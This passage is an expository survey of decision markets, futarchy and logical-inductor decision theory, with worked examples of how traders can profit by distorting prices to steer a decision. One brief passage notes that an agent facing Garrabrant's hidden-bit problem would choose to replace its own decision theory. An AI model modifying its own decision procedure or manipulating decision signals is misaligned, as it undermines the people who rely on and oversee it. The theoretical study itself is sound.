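In *Policy Markets*, a short 1996 note, Hanson asks how voters could find out whether electing a candidate would make war more likely. One market takes bets on war and refunds them if the candidate loses. A second takes the same bets but refunds them if the candidate wins. The difference between the two prices estimates how the risk of war depends on the election.

Traders can get the same estimates without refunds by trading four assets, one for each combination of win or loss and war or peace. Each asset pays $1 only if its combination occurs. If "wins and war" costs $0.03 and "wins and peace" costs $0.57, the pair costs $0.60, and the probability of war given a win is 0.03 / 0.60, or 5%. An LIDT agent divides one price by another in the same way.

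Hanson later turned this into a form of government called futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when betting market prices clearly implied that it would raise that measure. In *Futarchy*, Hanson argues that markets collect scattered knowledge well because they pay anyone who corrects a mistaken price. For example, Florida orange juice futures prices improve on government weather forecasts. But the market refunds bets on a rejected policy, so traders earn nothing for correcting its price.

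### Profiting from a false forecast

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market puts developer A's chance at 60% and developer B's at 80%. A trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%.

If the trader is honest, he buys shares in A until they cost 70 cents. The manager still hires B, so the market refunds the bets on A and the trader earns nothing.

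Suppose he also sells shares in B until their price falls to 65 cents. The manager now hires A, whom the trader considers the worse developer. The trader sold shares in B for less than he thinks they are worth, but the market refunds those sales. If he bought 100 shares in A at an average of 65 cents, he expects to make $5, because he thinks each is worth 70 cents.

The trader does not care who gets the job. He profits only because his bets on A take effect while his bets on B are cancelled. Other traders may buy B's shares back up if they have time, so this manipulation is easiest for whoever trades last. In a logical inductor, the traders are programs and need no motive to have this effect. Any program whose trades lower an action's estimated value enough to prevent it gets its money back, like the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem.

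Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, work out a similar example exactly, using a scoring rule, which is a formula for paying forecasters according to what happens. If a forecaster gives outcome o the probability p(o), the quadratic rule pays

S(p, o) = 2p(o) − Σ p(x)²

with the sum running over all outcomes x. Each trader in the market receives the score of his own forecast minus the score of the one before it. A trader whose real belief is q maximises his expected score by reporting q. If he reports p instead, he expects to lose Σ (p(x) − q(x))².

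In the example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If he reports these beliefs, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he has not improved the forecast for wind. If he corrects the forecast for solar but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and his expected payment is (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 2/9.

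### Why every option needs a chance

Othman and Sandholm gave the first formal analysis of this problem in 2010. They proved, as Chen and colleagues report, that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best choice for every trader in the market.

Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision method that can give an option no chance of being chosen. Suppose the company will certainly not choose wind, and two traders agree about solar but disagree about wind. Nobody will check their forecasts for wind, so any given report has the same expected score for both of them. One trader's honest report must have an expected score at least as high as the other's, so the other trader would lose nothing by copying it. The scoring rule therefore cannot make honesty strictly best for both.

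If every option has some chance of being chosen, the decision-maker can restore the incentive to be honest by dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose the company chooses solar with probability 0.95 and wind with probability 0.05. A score for wind is then multiplied by 20, but the trader has only a 1 in 20 chance of receiving it. He therefore expects as much as he would from two separate markets that both paid out, and he gains nothing by steering the decision. In the energy example, he expects about 0.22 for correcting the forecast for solar. Falsely claiming that wind has no chance would lower his expected score by (2/5)² + (2/5)², or 0.32, so he does better by reporting honestly.

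This guarantee applies to one forecast at a time. A trader who can make several forecasts may mislead others first and profit by correcting them later. The method can also be expensive, because the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance of choosing some option approaches zero. The manager must also be willing to hire the slower developer occasionally, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior".

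Later work partly addresses these practical difficulties. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how traders could buy and sell securities instead of submitting forecasts, with the same expected payoffs. Chen and colleagues (2014) also consider asking a single expert only to recommend an option. A decision-maker who wants the highest expected value can then reward honesty without choosing at random, but does not learn how good the other options are.

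An LIDT agent explores for much the same reason that these decision-makers randomise, but a logical inductor does not scale up the payments for rare actions. It relies on repeated decisions to bankrupt traders who misprice an action, so this approach does not help a company that makes a decision only once.

### Correlation and effect

Market prices can mislead decision makers even when traders are honest. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 forum post by Anders_H, argues that an agent following CDT should not base decisions on these prices, because they are not estimates of what its actions would cause. Dynomight restated the objection in 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which started a long exchange with futarchy's defenders.

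In one of Dynomight's examples, a company's chair may fire the chief executive. The numbers here are invented. Each share is worth $300, and replacing the chief executive would add $10. There is a 20% chance that the chair holds a grudge against him. If she does, she will certainly fire him, and she will also harm the company in other ways that cost $100 a share. If she does not, she will fire him with probability 1/4.

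Half of all firings then come from a grudge. Shares are worth $210 after those firings and $310 after the others, so the market price conditional on a firing is $260. The price conditional on keeping him is $300. These prices seem to favor keeping him, although firing him would add $10 to the share value whether or not the chair has a grudge. The prices are accurate as conditional probabilities, but a firing is also evidence that the chair has a grudge.

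Dynomight uses an example with two coins to challenge the idea that letting the market make the decision would remove the chair's motives from the problem. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and you think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. At the end of the week, the organiser flips the coin with the more expensive contract and refunds bets on the other.

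You would pay at most 60 cents for a contract on A, but you might pay 90 cents for one on B if you expect other traders to find out whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, they will bid up its price, the organiser will flip it, and you will gain 10 cents. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will not flip it, and you will get your money back. You would therefore pay more for the contract on B even though you think B is slightly less likely to land heads.

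Dynomight also argues that if the market refunds bets when the price ends below some threshold, no change in the payouts can make people always bid their true beliefs. Two people may agree about everything that happens if the bets stand and disagree only about what happens if the market cancels them. Any contract is then worth the same to both under any payout formula. Chen and colleagues used essentially the same argument to show that every option needs some chance of being chosen. One commenter objected that in a choice between two options, the disagreement would affect the price in the other option's market, and that a decision-maker needs the market only to pick the best option, not to price every option correctly.

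### The defenders' replies

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices can be badly biased, but says this happens only when new information appears after traders set the price and before somebody makes the decision. In the coin example, the nature of coin B is revealed after people bid and before the organiser chooses. Hanson therefore recommends announcing decisions shortly before making them and letting insiders trade, so that prices reflect what the decision-maker knows.

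Somebody ran the coin example as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. Traders had bid B well above A before the reveal, but the final prices were accurate. Dynomight then proposed a version without a fixed closing time. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. In this version, the price of B stays too high until the decision. Hanson agreed and suggested opening a new market just before each time a decision is possible, with "wait" as a third option.

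Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* also considers using chance. A decision-maker could roll two dice and, on a double one, flip a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Traders would then bet on what follows a double one together with each result of the coin. LICDT, the causal version of the exploring agent, applies the same idea by considering only what happened after it explored. Because random changes could be harmful, Hanson prefers to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise have accepted. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. It seems they would, because most rejections would still happen for the usual reasons and be evidence about those reasons.

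Nate Soares, commenting on Dynomight's post, defends the market's choice but not all of its prices. Suppose you think a coin is 40% likely to land heads, and you accidentally bid its price up to 51 cents, just enough for the organiser to flip it. You caused the high price yourself, so you shouldn't take it as a sign that someone has discovered the coin is good, and you should sell. In general, a trader whose bid would put an option in first place has to believe that the option is worth its price. Prices of options that are unlikely to win may be inaccurate, but in Soares's view this does not show that the market will pick the wrong option.

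Dynomight accepts this for someone who knows they are bidding last, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last moment. For anyone else, an option's winning still reveals something about other traders' beliefs. Soares also concedes that a rich manipulator could probably push through a bad choice. Bets on the rejected option never settle, so better-informed traders cannot take the manipulator's money.

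Hanson's conditions seem reasonable for a company or a government. An LIDT agent meets them almost automatically, because it reads its prices and immediately acts on them. However, the agent facing XOR Blackmail also acts on its prices, and they still mislead it, because the blackmailer knows more than the market does about what the agent will do. So Hanson's conditions are enough only if nobody can foresee the decision better than the traders can. In the discussion of Dynomight's post, Hanson says only that the traders and the decision-maker should use the same kind of conditional, and he does not claim to settle which kind an agent should use.

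### Testing promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a series of decisions, each with a finite set of options. On each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not require estimates for the options the agent rejects, and it does not define what reward they would have brought.

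Instead of traders, the theory has hypotheses. On each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The promise works rather like a bid for control of the decision, because the agent needs a reason to ignore a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
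- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendation on some of them. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over these tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

The second condition covers every hypothesis in a chosen class, such as those a computer can evaluate within a certain time limit. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent with limited computing power can meet both conditions.

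In the five-and-ten problem with rewards of 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten, the agent cannot keep taking the five and estimating 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the ten and predicts a reward of 1, which is higher than the agent's estimate, so the agent has to test it. Each test gives a reward of exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent cannot keep rejecting it. The agent's estimate must eventually rise to 1, and since it may not overestimate, it must take the ten on almost all rounds. Unlike the rich trader, a hypothesis that predicts 0 from the ten cannot prevent this, because the agent only has to respond to predictions that are higher than its own estimate.

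The paper's main example involves logical uncertainty. On round t, the agent can take a known reward x_t or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. We assume the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance. A hypothesis that recommends x_t and promises x_t is always accurate, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x_t. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. Tests of it pay 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. To earn what it estimates, the agent has to bet on the digit when x_t is below 0.5 and take x_t when it is above 0.5, apart from a vanishing fraction of rounds.

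The theory also handles a choice for which a logically omniscient agent has no stable answer. Option a₀ pays 1/2. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise. If the omniscient agent chose a₀, it would know that a₁ was worth 1 and would prefer a₁. If it chose a₁, it would know that a₁ was worth 0 and would prefer a₀. The inductive agent learns to take a₀, because a hypothesis that recommends a₀ and predicts a payoff of 1/2 is always correct. Whenever the agent tests a hypothesis that predicts 1 from a₁, it takes a₁ and receives 0. The agent never has to decide whether a₁ would have paid 1 when it took a₀, though that may be true in some sense.

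Testing is still a form of exploration, so the theory does not protect an agent from an action that is disastrous the first time. The theory also does not change the result in Newcomb's problem. In Demski's version, two-boxing brings 10p, where p is the probability that the box is full, and one-boxing brings 1 less. (Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 11 keeps them all between 0 and 1.) A hypothesis that can compute p can recommend two-boxing and promise 10p, and two-boxing delivers that amount on average. The agent's estimate must then reach 10p, and only two-boxing earns that much, so the agent learns to two-box. Like the exploring agents, it learns to one-box if the predictor also foresees its tests.

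When two of these agents play a repeated game against each other, they can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theory does not imply that they will cooperate.

### How closely LIDT resembles a decision market

A government that rejects a policy could have adopted it, but when a deterministic program A_n returns 5, a conditional contract on "A_n returns 10" depends on a mathematical falsehood.

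Decision markets also normally rely on someone outside the market to settle the bets, such as a statistical office that measures welfare after a policy takes effect. A logical inductor has only its own theorem prover, which works out the agent's action and the resulting utility from their definitions. A government is also separate from the market it consults, whereas an LIDT agent can read the prices of sentences about its own action, and those prices help determine what it does. A predictor may use them too.

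| Decision market | LIDT | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | An output of the agent's program | The program cannot return any output except its actual one |
| A measure of welfare | The utility quantity U_n | U_n is a mathematical quantity and may depend on the market's own prices |
| Human speculators | Traders | Traders are programs and need no motive to mislead |
| A bet with a refund | A conditional contract | The refund is the same, but the condition is a mathematical sentence |
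| An official who measures the result | A theorem prover | There is no outside judge |
| A decision-maker who consults the market | The agent A_n | The agent can read prices for its own action |
| A random choice, with payments scaled up | Exploration | The agent has no dice, and the inductor does not scale payments |

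## Can the order in which facts are proved supply the direction?

The theorem prover behind a logical inductor settles facts in an order, which might supply the direction of dependence that the inductor's conditional prices lack. This suggests that when an agent evaluates a logical counterfactual by supposing an action, it should hold fixed whatever it could establish early and let whatever takes longer change. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would hold the source code and the rules of arithmetic fixed, while its output, the prediction and the payoff could all vary together. A fact could count as early if it has a short proof, or if it is settled by a certain day of the market.

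### Pricing impossible worlds

Eisenstat's counterexample refuted the conjecture that short proofs identify counterfactual consequences, but the conjecture gave definite answers about impossible suppositions. *Counterfactual Induction*, a forum post, builds a market on the same idea. One motive is that a logical inductor can learn that a family of sentences is false long before it has disproved each one. The prices of those sentences then fall almost to zero, and traders can very cheaply distort any price conditional on them. The other motive is that people do not seem to answer what-if questions by dividing one probability by another. To judge how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect pencil prices, we imagine the shortage and consider what pencils would cost.

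The market therefore keeps separate prices for each supposition H. The supposition may be false, as long as Boolean algebra alone does not refute it. "A() returns 2" qualifies even if A() returns 1, because refuting it takes arithmetic. The post's first guess at the value of a sentence φ in the world where H holds compares the lengths of two proofs:

V_H(φ) = (shortest contradiction from H and φ) / (shortest contradiction from H)

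If H leads to a contradiction in 1,000 steps by itself, but in 50 steps once we add φ, then φ has a value of 0.05.

This formula fails for sentences that have nothing to do with H. Neither φ nor its negation then brings the contradiction any closer, so both have a value of 1, when the two values should add up to 1. If there is no contradiction to find, the formula divides infinity by infinity. The post therefore treats the ratio only as an upper limit on the value (with a small change to the denominator) and adds four rules:

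- The values of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
- H itself has a value of 1.
- Two sentences have the same value if Boolean algebra, given H, shows that they are equivalent.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the value of φ plus the value of ψ.

In a follow-up, *Counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof*, a trader who bets against φ in the world of H gains the price of φ minus its value. The theorem combines all the traders' bets and states that some set of prices leaves this combined trader with no gain under any assignment of values that the rules and the proofs found so far allow. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some prices are the market's best reply to the bets they provoke. It also assumes that some assignment of values satisfies all the rules at once. The first post expresses fair confidence in this assumption but reports trouble proving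 it once the rule about "or" was included.

The wording of a sentence affects its value because it affects how quickly a prover can refute the sentence. A long, complicated sentence may claim more than a short one and still have a higher limit, because the prover has to expand it first. The market's prices correct for this when Boolean algebra can detect the relation between the sentences, but not necessarily when detecting it takes arithmetic. If a program can return only 1 or 2, "A() returns 2" and "A() does not return 1" are equivalent, but we have to read the code to see this. An agent might therefore get different answers depending on which sentence it supposes. In an ordinary logical inductor, such differences fade as the market learns that the sentences are equivalent. Here the difference can be permanent, because the lengths of the shortest proofs never change.

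The values are not probabilities either. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen. The rules allow a value of 1/2 for each event, each pair and each group of three. If the market's prices were probabilities, the prices of the four groups of three would add up to 3, because each event belongs to three groups. A trader could sell one share in each group for a total of 3 and owe only 2. The market has to give up ordinary probabilities to avoid this loss, which makes expected utility harder to define. For example, three possible payoffs might each have a value of 1/2, and an agent would need a way to average the payoffs with weights that add up to 1.5.

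None of this supplies a direction. A reader asked what happens if φ and ψ each have a short proof from the other, and the author replied that each should then have a high value when we suppose the other, provided both are hard to refute. So "box B is empty" should have a high value when we suppose that A() returns 2, and vice versa.

Eisenstat's counterexample also applies here, in the version where the agent searches only proofs of up to n steps and takes action 2. Action 1 together with a payoff of 10 leads to a contradiction quickly, say in 200 steps. Action 1 alone leads to one only after more than n steps, say a million. The payoff of 10, which is the intuitive answer, therefore has a value of at most 0.0002. No trader can profit by correcting this value, because the market's rules define it as the right one.

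### Going back to an earlier day

Another way to separate what stays fixed from what may vary is to use a logical inductor's prices on an early day k. If those prices leave the agent's action on day n uncertain, every action can have a price well above zero, so calculating conditional prices does not involve dividing by almost zero. Facts already settled by day k stay the same whichever action the agent supposes. Other facts change only if the day-k prices connect them with the action.

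But the connection may run the wrong way, from the fact to the action. Suppose a remote digit of π is even or odd with equal probability on day k, and the agent loses 10 if it is even. Some action would gain the agent 1 and affect nothing else. On half of all days, a flaw in the agent's program overrides its decision, forcing the action if the digit is even and blocking it if the digit is odd. If the market predicts that the agent will decide against the action, the action can occur only if the flaw forces it, so given the action, the digit is even. At day k's prices, the expected value with the action is therefore 1 − 10 = −9. Without the action, the digit is even with probability 1/3, and the expected value is about −3.3. The agent decides against the action and needlessly gives up 1, since it cannot change π.

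This is the smoking lesion with a digit in place of the lesion, and waiting until the market has computed the digit would solve it. But Newcomb's problem requires a day before the market has computed the prediction. If the market can compute the prediction by day 100 and the digit only by day 500, no single day works for an agent whose problem contains both.

### Counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin

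Some problems give an agent a reason to ignore what it knows even when the direction of dependence is not in doubt. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) discusses a version of counterfactual mugging in which a predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin flip. If the digit is even, she asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

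Before an agent has worked out the digit, it values the policy of paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. Once it knows that the digit is even, paying only costs it $100. A perfect account of logical counterfactuals would not change the second calculation, because the digit does not depend on the payment. The agent pays only if it follows the policy that looked best before it knew the digit, as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends.

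Garrabrant's second obstacle, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, puts a problem of this kind into the setting of logical inductors. It uses two of them. The agent A_n, which again takes either five or ten, consults the prices P_n. A predictor has a much more powerful inductor, Q_n. Each day has a hidden bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot settle. The agent's inductor receives the bit by day n, while the predictor's receives it only much later. In every other respect the predictor knows more. She can foresee when the agent will explore, and she knows exactly what it would do if someone fed it a false value of the bit. The utility is

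U_n = (A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000

When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor thinks it would have taken the five had the bit been 0. Multiplied by 1,000 and leaving out exploration, the four possible policies bring:

| Action if the bit is 0 | Action if the bit is 1 | Payoff if 0 | Payoff if 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
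| Five | Ten | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Five | Five | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Ten | Five | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The agent learns to take the ten in both cases. When the bit is 0, the agent cannot get the reward, so taking the ten yields 5 more. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done in the other case. Its present action does not affect that, so taking the ten again yields 5 more. The agent averages 10, while the second policy would average 57.5.

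The agent does worse because it knows the bit. If it did not, it would have to act the same way in both cases, and it would learn from exploration that taking the five brings 55 on average and taking the ten only 10, because the predictor foresees explored actions too. The loss remains even though the first obstacle, where the predictor knew no more than the agent, is gone.

Garrabrant admits the problem may look contrived but thinks its structure is common. Someone who wants to be able to keep a secret may have to act guarded even when they have none, and poker players similarly have reason to play weak and strong hands the same way. The problem also makes the agent unstable. Before it learns the bit, it can see that it will take the ten either way and would prefer to commit to taking the five if the bit is 0, so it would choose to replace its own decision theory.

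### Why there is no prior to return to

A Bayesian agent could handle the hidden bit by going back to its prior, the probabilities it held before any evidence. All its later beliefs come from conditioning that prior on its observations, so it can still work out which policy is best under the prior. A logical inductor's beliefs do not have this form. Its first day's prices are not carefully chosen probabilities over all the ways mathematics might turn out, and its later prices come from trading and new proofs, not from conditioning the first ones.

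*Universal inductors* was an early step towards a logically updateless version of UDT. The prices of a universal inductor define a true probability distribution over worlds, where a world assigns a truth value to every sentence. An agent could use this distribution to choose a policy, a function from the theorems it will later see to its action. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this does not work. The inductor is uncertain about which theory describes its world, which is different from being uncertain about the results of computations. A program that prints the digits of π is shorter than one that follows π for a billion digits and then departs from it, so a powerful universal inductor gives the second sequence a much lower probability. The inductor therefore assigns good probabilities to remote digits of π even without being told that it is dealing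 with PA. An agent that uses this prior in counterfactual mugging already knows how the coin landed.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* replaces the prior with a long series of similar problems, one for each digit of π. Over the whole series, an agent that always pays averages about $4,950 and one that always refuses averages nothing. Demski's proposed agent follows whichever strategy has the best average so far, and switches only if another is better by more than a set margin. But the result depends on which problems the series includes. If it includes only the even digits, paying loses $100 every time, although the agent faces the same situation in each case. Demski observes that the choice of series replaces the choice of prior and is just as arbitrary. The method also assumes a trustworthy account of what the other strategies would have earned, so it cannot supply one.

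### Choosing a policy on an early day

The two-stage method that Demski sketched in *Predictable Exploration* became a definite proposal a few months later, when Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, replaced the missing prior with an early market. The agent for day n first runs its inductor only to a much earlier day f(n), such as the logarithm of n. For n equal to a million, using logarithms to base 2, that is about day 20. It then does the following:

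1. It considers a set of policies. Each is a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an action.
2. It uses the prices of day f(n) to estimate the expected utility of each policy, given that it adopts that policy.
3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate, or occasionally explores another one.
4. It runs the inductor on to day n and lets the policy choose the action.

A sentence that mentions n may be too long for the market to trade that early. In step 2 the agent therefore asks about any problem whose policies it would choose on that early day, and the policy handles the details of the actual problem. The set of policies also has to grow slowly. Otherwise most estimates would be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate would often be overrated.

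In the hidden-bit problem, the early market has not settled the value of b_n, so it can pick the policy that averages 57.5. It also gives the right answer in XOR Blackmail. It compares policies before any letter has arrived, finds that disasters are equally likely under all of them, and picks refusal. The digit that misled the agent with the faulty program does no harm here, because the early market cannot compute the digit, so the digit cannot influence the choice of policy.

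Everything depends on the choice of f. Take counterfactual mugging again, for an agent that acts on day 1,000. The early market has to know two things about the predictor's offer: how likely the digit is to be odd, and how likely she is to keep her word. With invented prices, the calculation might go like this:

| Day on which the agent chooses | Price of "the digit is odd" | Price of "she keeps her word" | Expected value of paying | Choice |
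|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.50 | $0.005 | −$25 | Refuse |
| 100 | $0.50 | $0.99 | $4,900 | Pay |
| 600 | $0 | $0.99 | −$100 | Refuse |

On day 10 the market's prices contain too little information about predictors to support a sensible choice. By day 600 they reflect the fact that the digit is even. Only a day between these two gives the result that an updateless agent wants, and if the digit were easy enough to compute by day 50, there might be no such day.

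The same can happen with an agent's knowledge of itself. In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers planting them to never existing. An early market, in which the agent's existence is still uncertain, will favour planting. If the agent's axioms already include facts about itself, even the first day's market may come too late to favour planting.

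Demski regards the choice of f as a trade-off. An earlier day makes the agent updateless about easier computations, but the agent also takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies and has to give weight to crazier possibilities. Stuart Armstrong suggested checking for problems of this kind at the beginning and deciding at once how to respond. Demski answered that the market's initial beliefs would be too poor for the agent to recognise them. Richard Ngo later proposed using a still earlier market to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra layers give more protection against learning too much but also make the first decision depend on an even less informed market. Soto thinks no general solution is possible, since "too early" means having learned too little and "too late" means having learned too much. To avoid both, an agent would already have to know which information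 it wants to use.

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", though one that solves more problems at once than any other he knew of. It fails on Troll Bridge, discussed below, for any f that keeps growing. It also locks the agent into a policy, whereas he would have liked an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without wanting to replace itself. By 2019, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he had come to doubt UDT, the ideal that policy selection imitates. He writes that UDT offers no conceptual tools for getting several agents to coordinate, and he suspects that this is connected to its trouble with logical uncertainty.

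### Difficulty or dependence?

In a passage added to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski concludes that the right logical counterfactuals do not exist. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and see what each one gets, so from that position it makes sense to ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. An agent inside the problem has only its conditional probabilities. It can recover something like the outside view by going back to an earlier state of knowledge, but each earlier state gives a different version. None of these versions has a special claim to be correct, although some come close to what we would intuitively want.

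Deciding early does affect what depends on what in one kind of case. If a short computation settles the agent's choice, a weaker predictor can run the same computation, and her prediction will depend on the choice. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* writes, "You place yourself upstream of more things if you think less before deciding."

The days of a logical inductor's market suit this purpose better than proof lengths. Suppose a predictor uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent to look for a proof that the agent will one-box. The agent has more time than the predictor but reasons only in PA. To gain by stopping early, the agent must be able to prove that it is still early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do. It must also have searched long enough to confirm that the predictor will not prove anything false in the time she has. Another comment on the post argues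 that probably no length of search meets both conditions, because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger theory without proving that the theory is sound, so it is quite likely to have a suitable period in which to decide.

Even so, the prediction depends on the agent's choice because the predictor computes that choice, and this would be true however late the agent's own market settled what she would choose. The order in which facts are proved matches the order of dependence when a prover happens to follow the program's steps, but otherwise it mostly reflects how hard each fact is to prove. If somebody found a much faster way to compute remote digits of π, the agent's early market might settle the digit before she chose a policy, and she would stop paying in counterfactual mugging. Yet the predictor would still follow the same rule, and the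 same things would depend on the agent's choice.

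## What rules should bets on counterfactuals obey?

Graphs, proof lengths and early market days all leave open what would follow from a false supposition about an agent's output. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) describes a view, which Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat, that researchers had been looking for the wrong thing and that there may be no single correct counterfactual to find. On this view, a theory should supply rules that an agent's counterfactual beliefs have to obey together, and leave the rest to the agent.

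### Coherence instead of correctness

Probability theory is the model for these rules. Its axioms don't determine how likely rain is, but they require a person who gives rain a probability of 30% to give dry weather 70%. Demski thinks that first asking which beliefs are objectively correct would have been the wrong way to invent these axioms.

A common defence of the axioms is the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee it a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers an agent that gives a logical truth a probability below 1. If the probability is 0.9, the agent will sell a bet for $0.90 and owe the buyer $1 if the sentence is true. Since the sentence has to be true, the agent is certain to lose $0.10.

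If counterfactuals are subjective in the same way, an agent may believe that the contents of box B depend on its output, much as it may believe that a coin is biased. It need not derive the direction of dependence from logic. The theory only has to specify which combinations of these beliefs are irrational.

Everyday counterfactuals are of little help in finding the rules. Demski suggests that they are conditional probabilities from another point of view, often the speaker's own at an earlier time. Someone who says "if it had rained, we would not have come" knows that they came, but before setting out they would have thought themselves unlikely to come if it rained. An agent making a decision needs a value for each of its actions now, and this analysis does not directly provide one.

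One natural rule is too strong. Robert Stalnaker proposed that the probability of the sentence "if B, then A" equals the probability of A given B. Suppose that this remains true whatever the agent learns. If it learns A, the probability of A given B becomes 1, so the conditional has probability 1. If it learns that A is false, the conditional has probability 0. Averaging over the two cases, the probability of the conditional is

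P(A) × 1 + P(not A) × 0 = P(A)

The probability of A given B would then always equal the probability of A, so no fact could be evidence for any other. Demski would have liked a similar rule for counterfactuals but admits that it may fail in a similar way.

### Permissive causal decision theory

Demski calls the most tolerant version of the subjective view permissive CDT, where causal decision theory (CDT) covers any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals, whether physical or logical. Write C(A|B) for "if B were true, A would be true". The theory has one basic axiom:

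C(A|B) and B together imply A.

Suppose an agent believes that it would get $10 if it took the ten-dollar bill. If it takes the bill and gets nothing, the belief was false. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action, but only by taking the action. If it takes the five-dollar bill instead, the axiom doesn't limit what it may continue to believe about the ten. The theory may have other axioms, as long as they allow a rational agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

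The agent always takes the action that looks counterfactually best. It has no chicken rule and, because of the risk of disaster, no forced exploration. It does experiment when the information is worth more than the expected loss, but not when the untried option might be ruinous. Suppose one option yields 5 every day, and an untried option has a 20% chance of yielding 10 every day and otherwise yields nothing. If the agent tries the new option, it loses 3 on average on the first day. But if it has 99 more days to use what it learns, it can expect to gain 99 later, so the experiment is worthwhile.

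Demski expects any proof that such agents learn well to require several assumptions. No action may be a trap from which the agent cannot recover, and the agent must get enough feedback about its utility. CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) probably also have to agree on the problem, which rules out Newcomb's problem and its relatives. In those problems, the payoff an action would have depends on which action the agent actually takes, so the agent cannot tell the competing hypotheses apart by experiment alone. According to permissive CDT, the agent can then do no better than choose the hypothesis it finds most plausible.

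### Two hypotheses about Newcomb's problem

Demski illustrates the difficulty with a repeated Newcomb's problem. On each round, the small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor that trades shares in counterfactual payoffs. A share in one-boxing is worth what the agent would get that round if it one-boxed, and a share in two-boxing works the same way.

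Let p be the market's probability that the agent will one-box. Traders who accept the physical hypothesis think the agent's choice cannot affect the big box, which is full with probability p. They value one-boxing at 10p and two-boxing at 1 + 10p. Traders who accept the logical hypothesis think the prediction changes with the choice, so they value one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1.

| p | One-boxing, physical | Two-boxing, physical | One-boxing, logical | Two-boxing, logical |
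|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

When the market assigns probability 1 to two-boxing, both groups value two-boxing at 1 and disagree only about the option the agent will not take. The same is true of one-boxing when p is 1. Rounds in which everyone can foresee the choice therefore provide no evidence about which group is right.

Suppose the physical traders hold most of the wealth and set the prices. Two-boxing looks better to the agent by 1 on the current round, but the agent also values experimenting, which may bring the two options so close that nobody can predict its choice. With p at 0.5, the physical traders value one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 6. The agent will get 10 if it one-boxes and 1 if it two-boxes. The logical traders are right about whichever action the agent takes, so they should make money.

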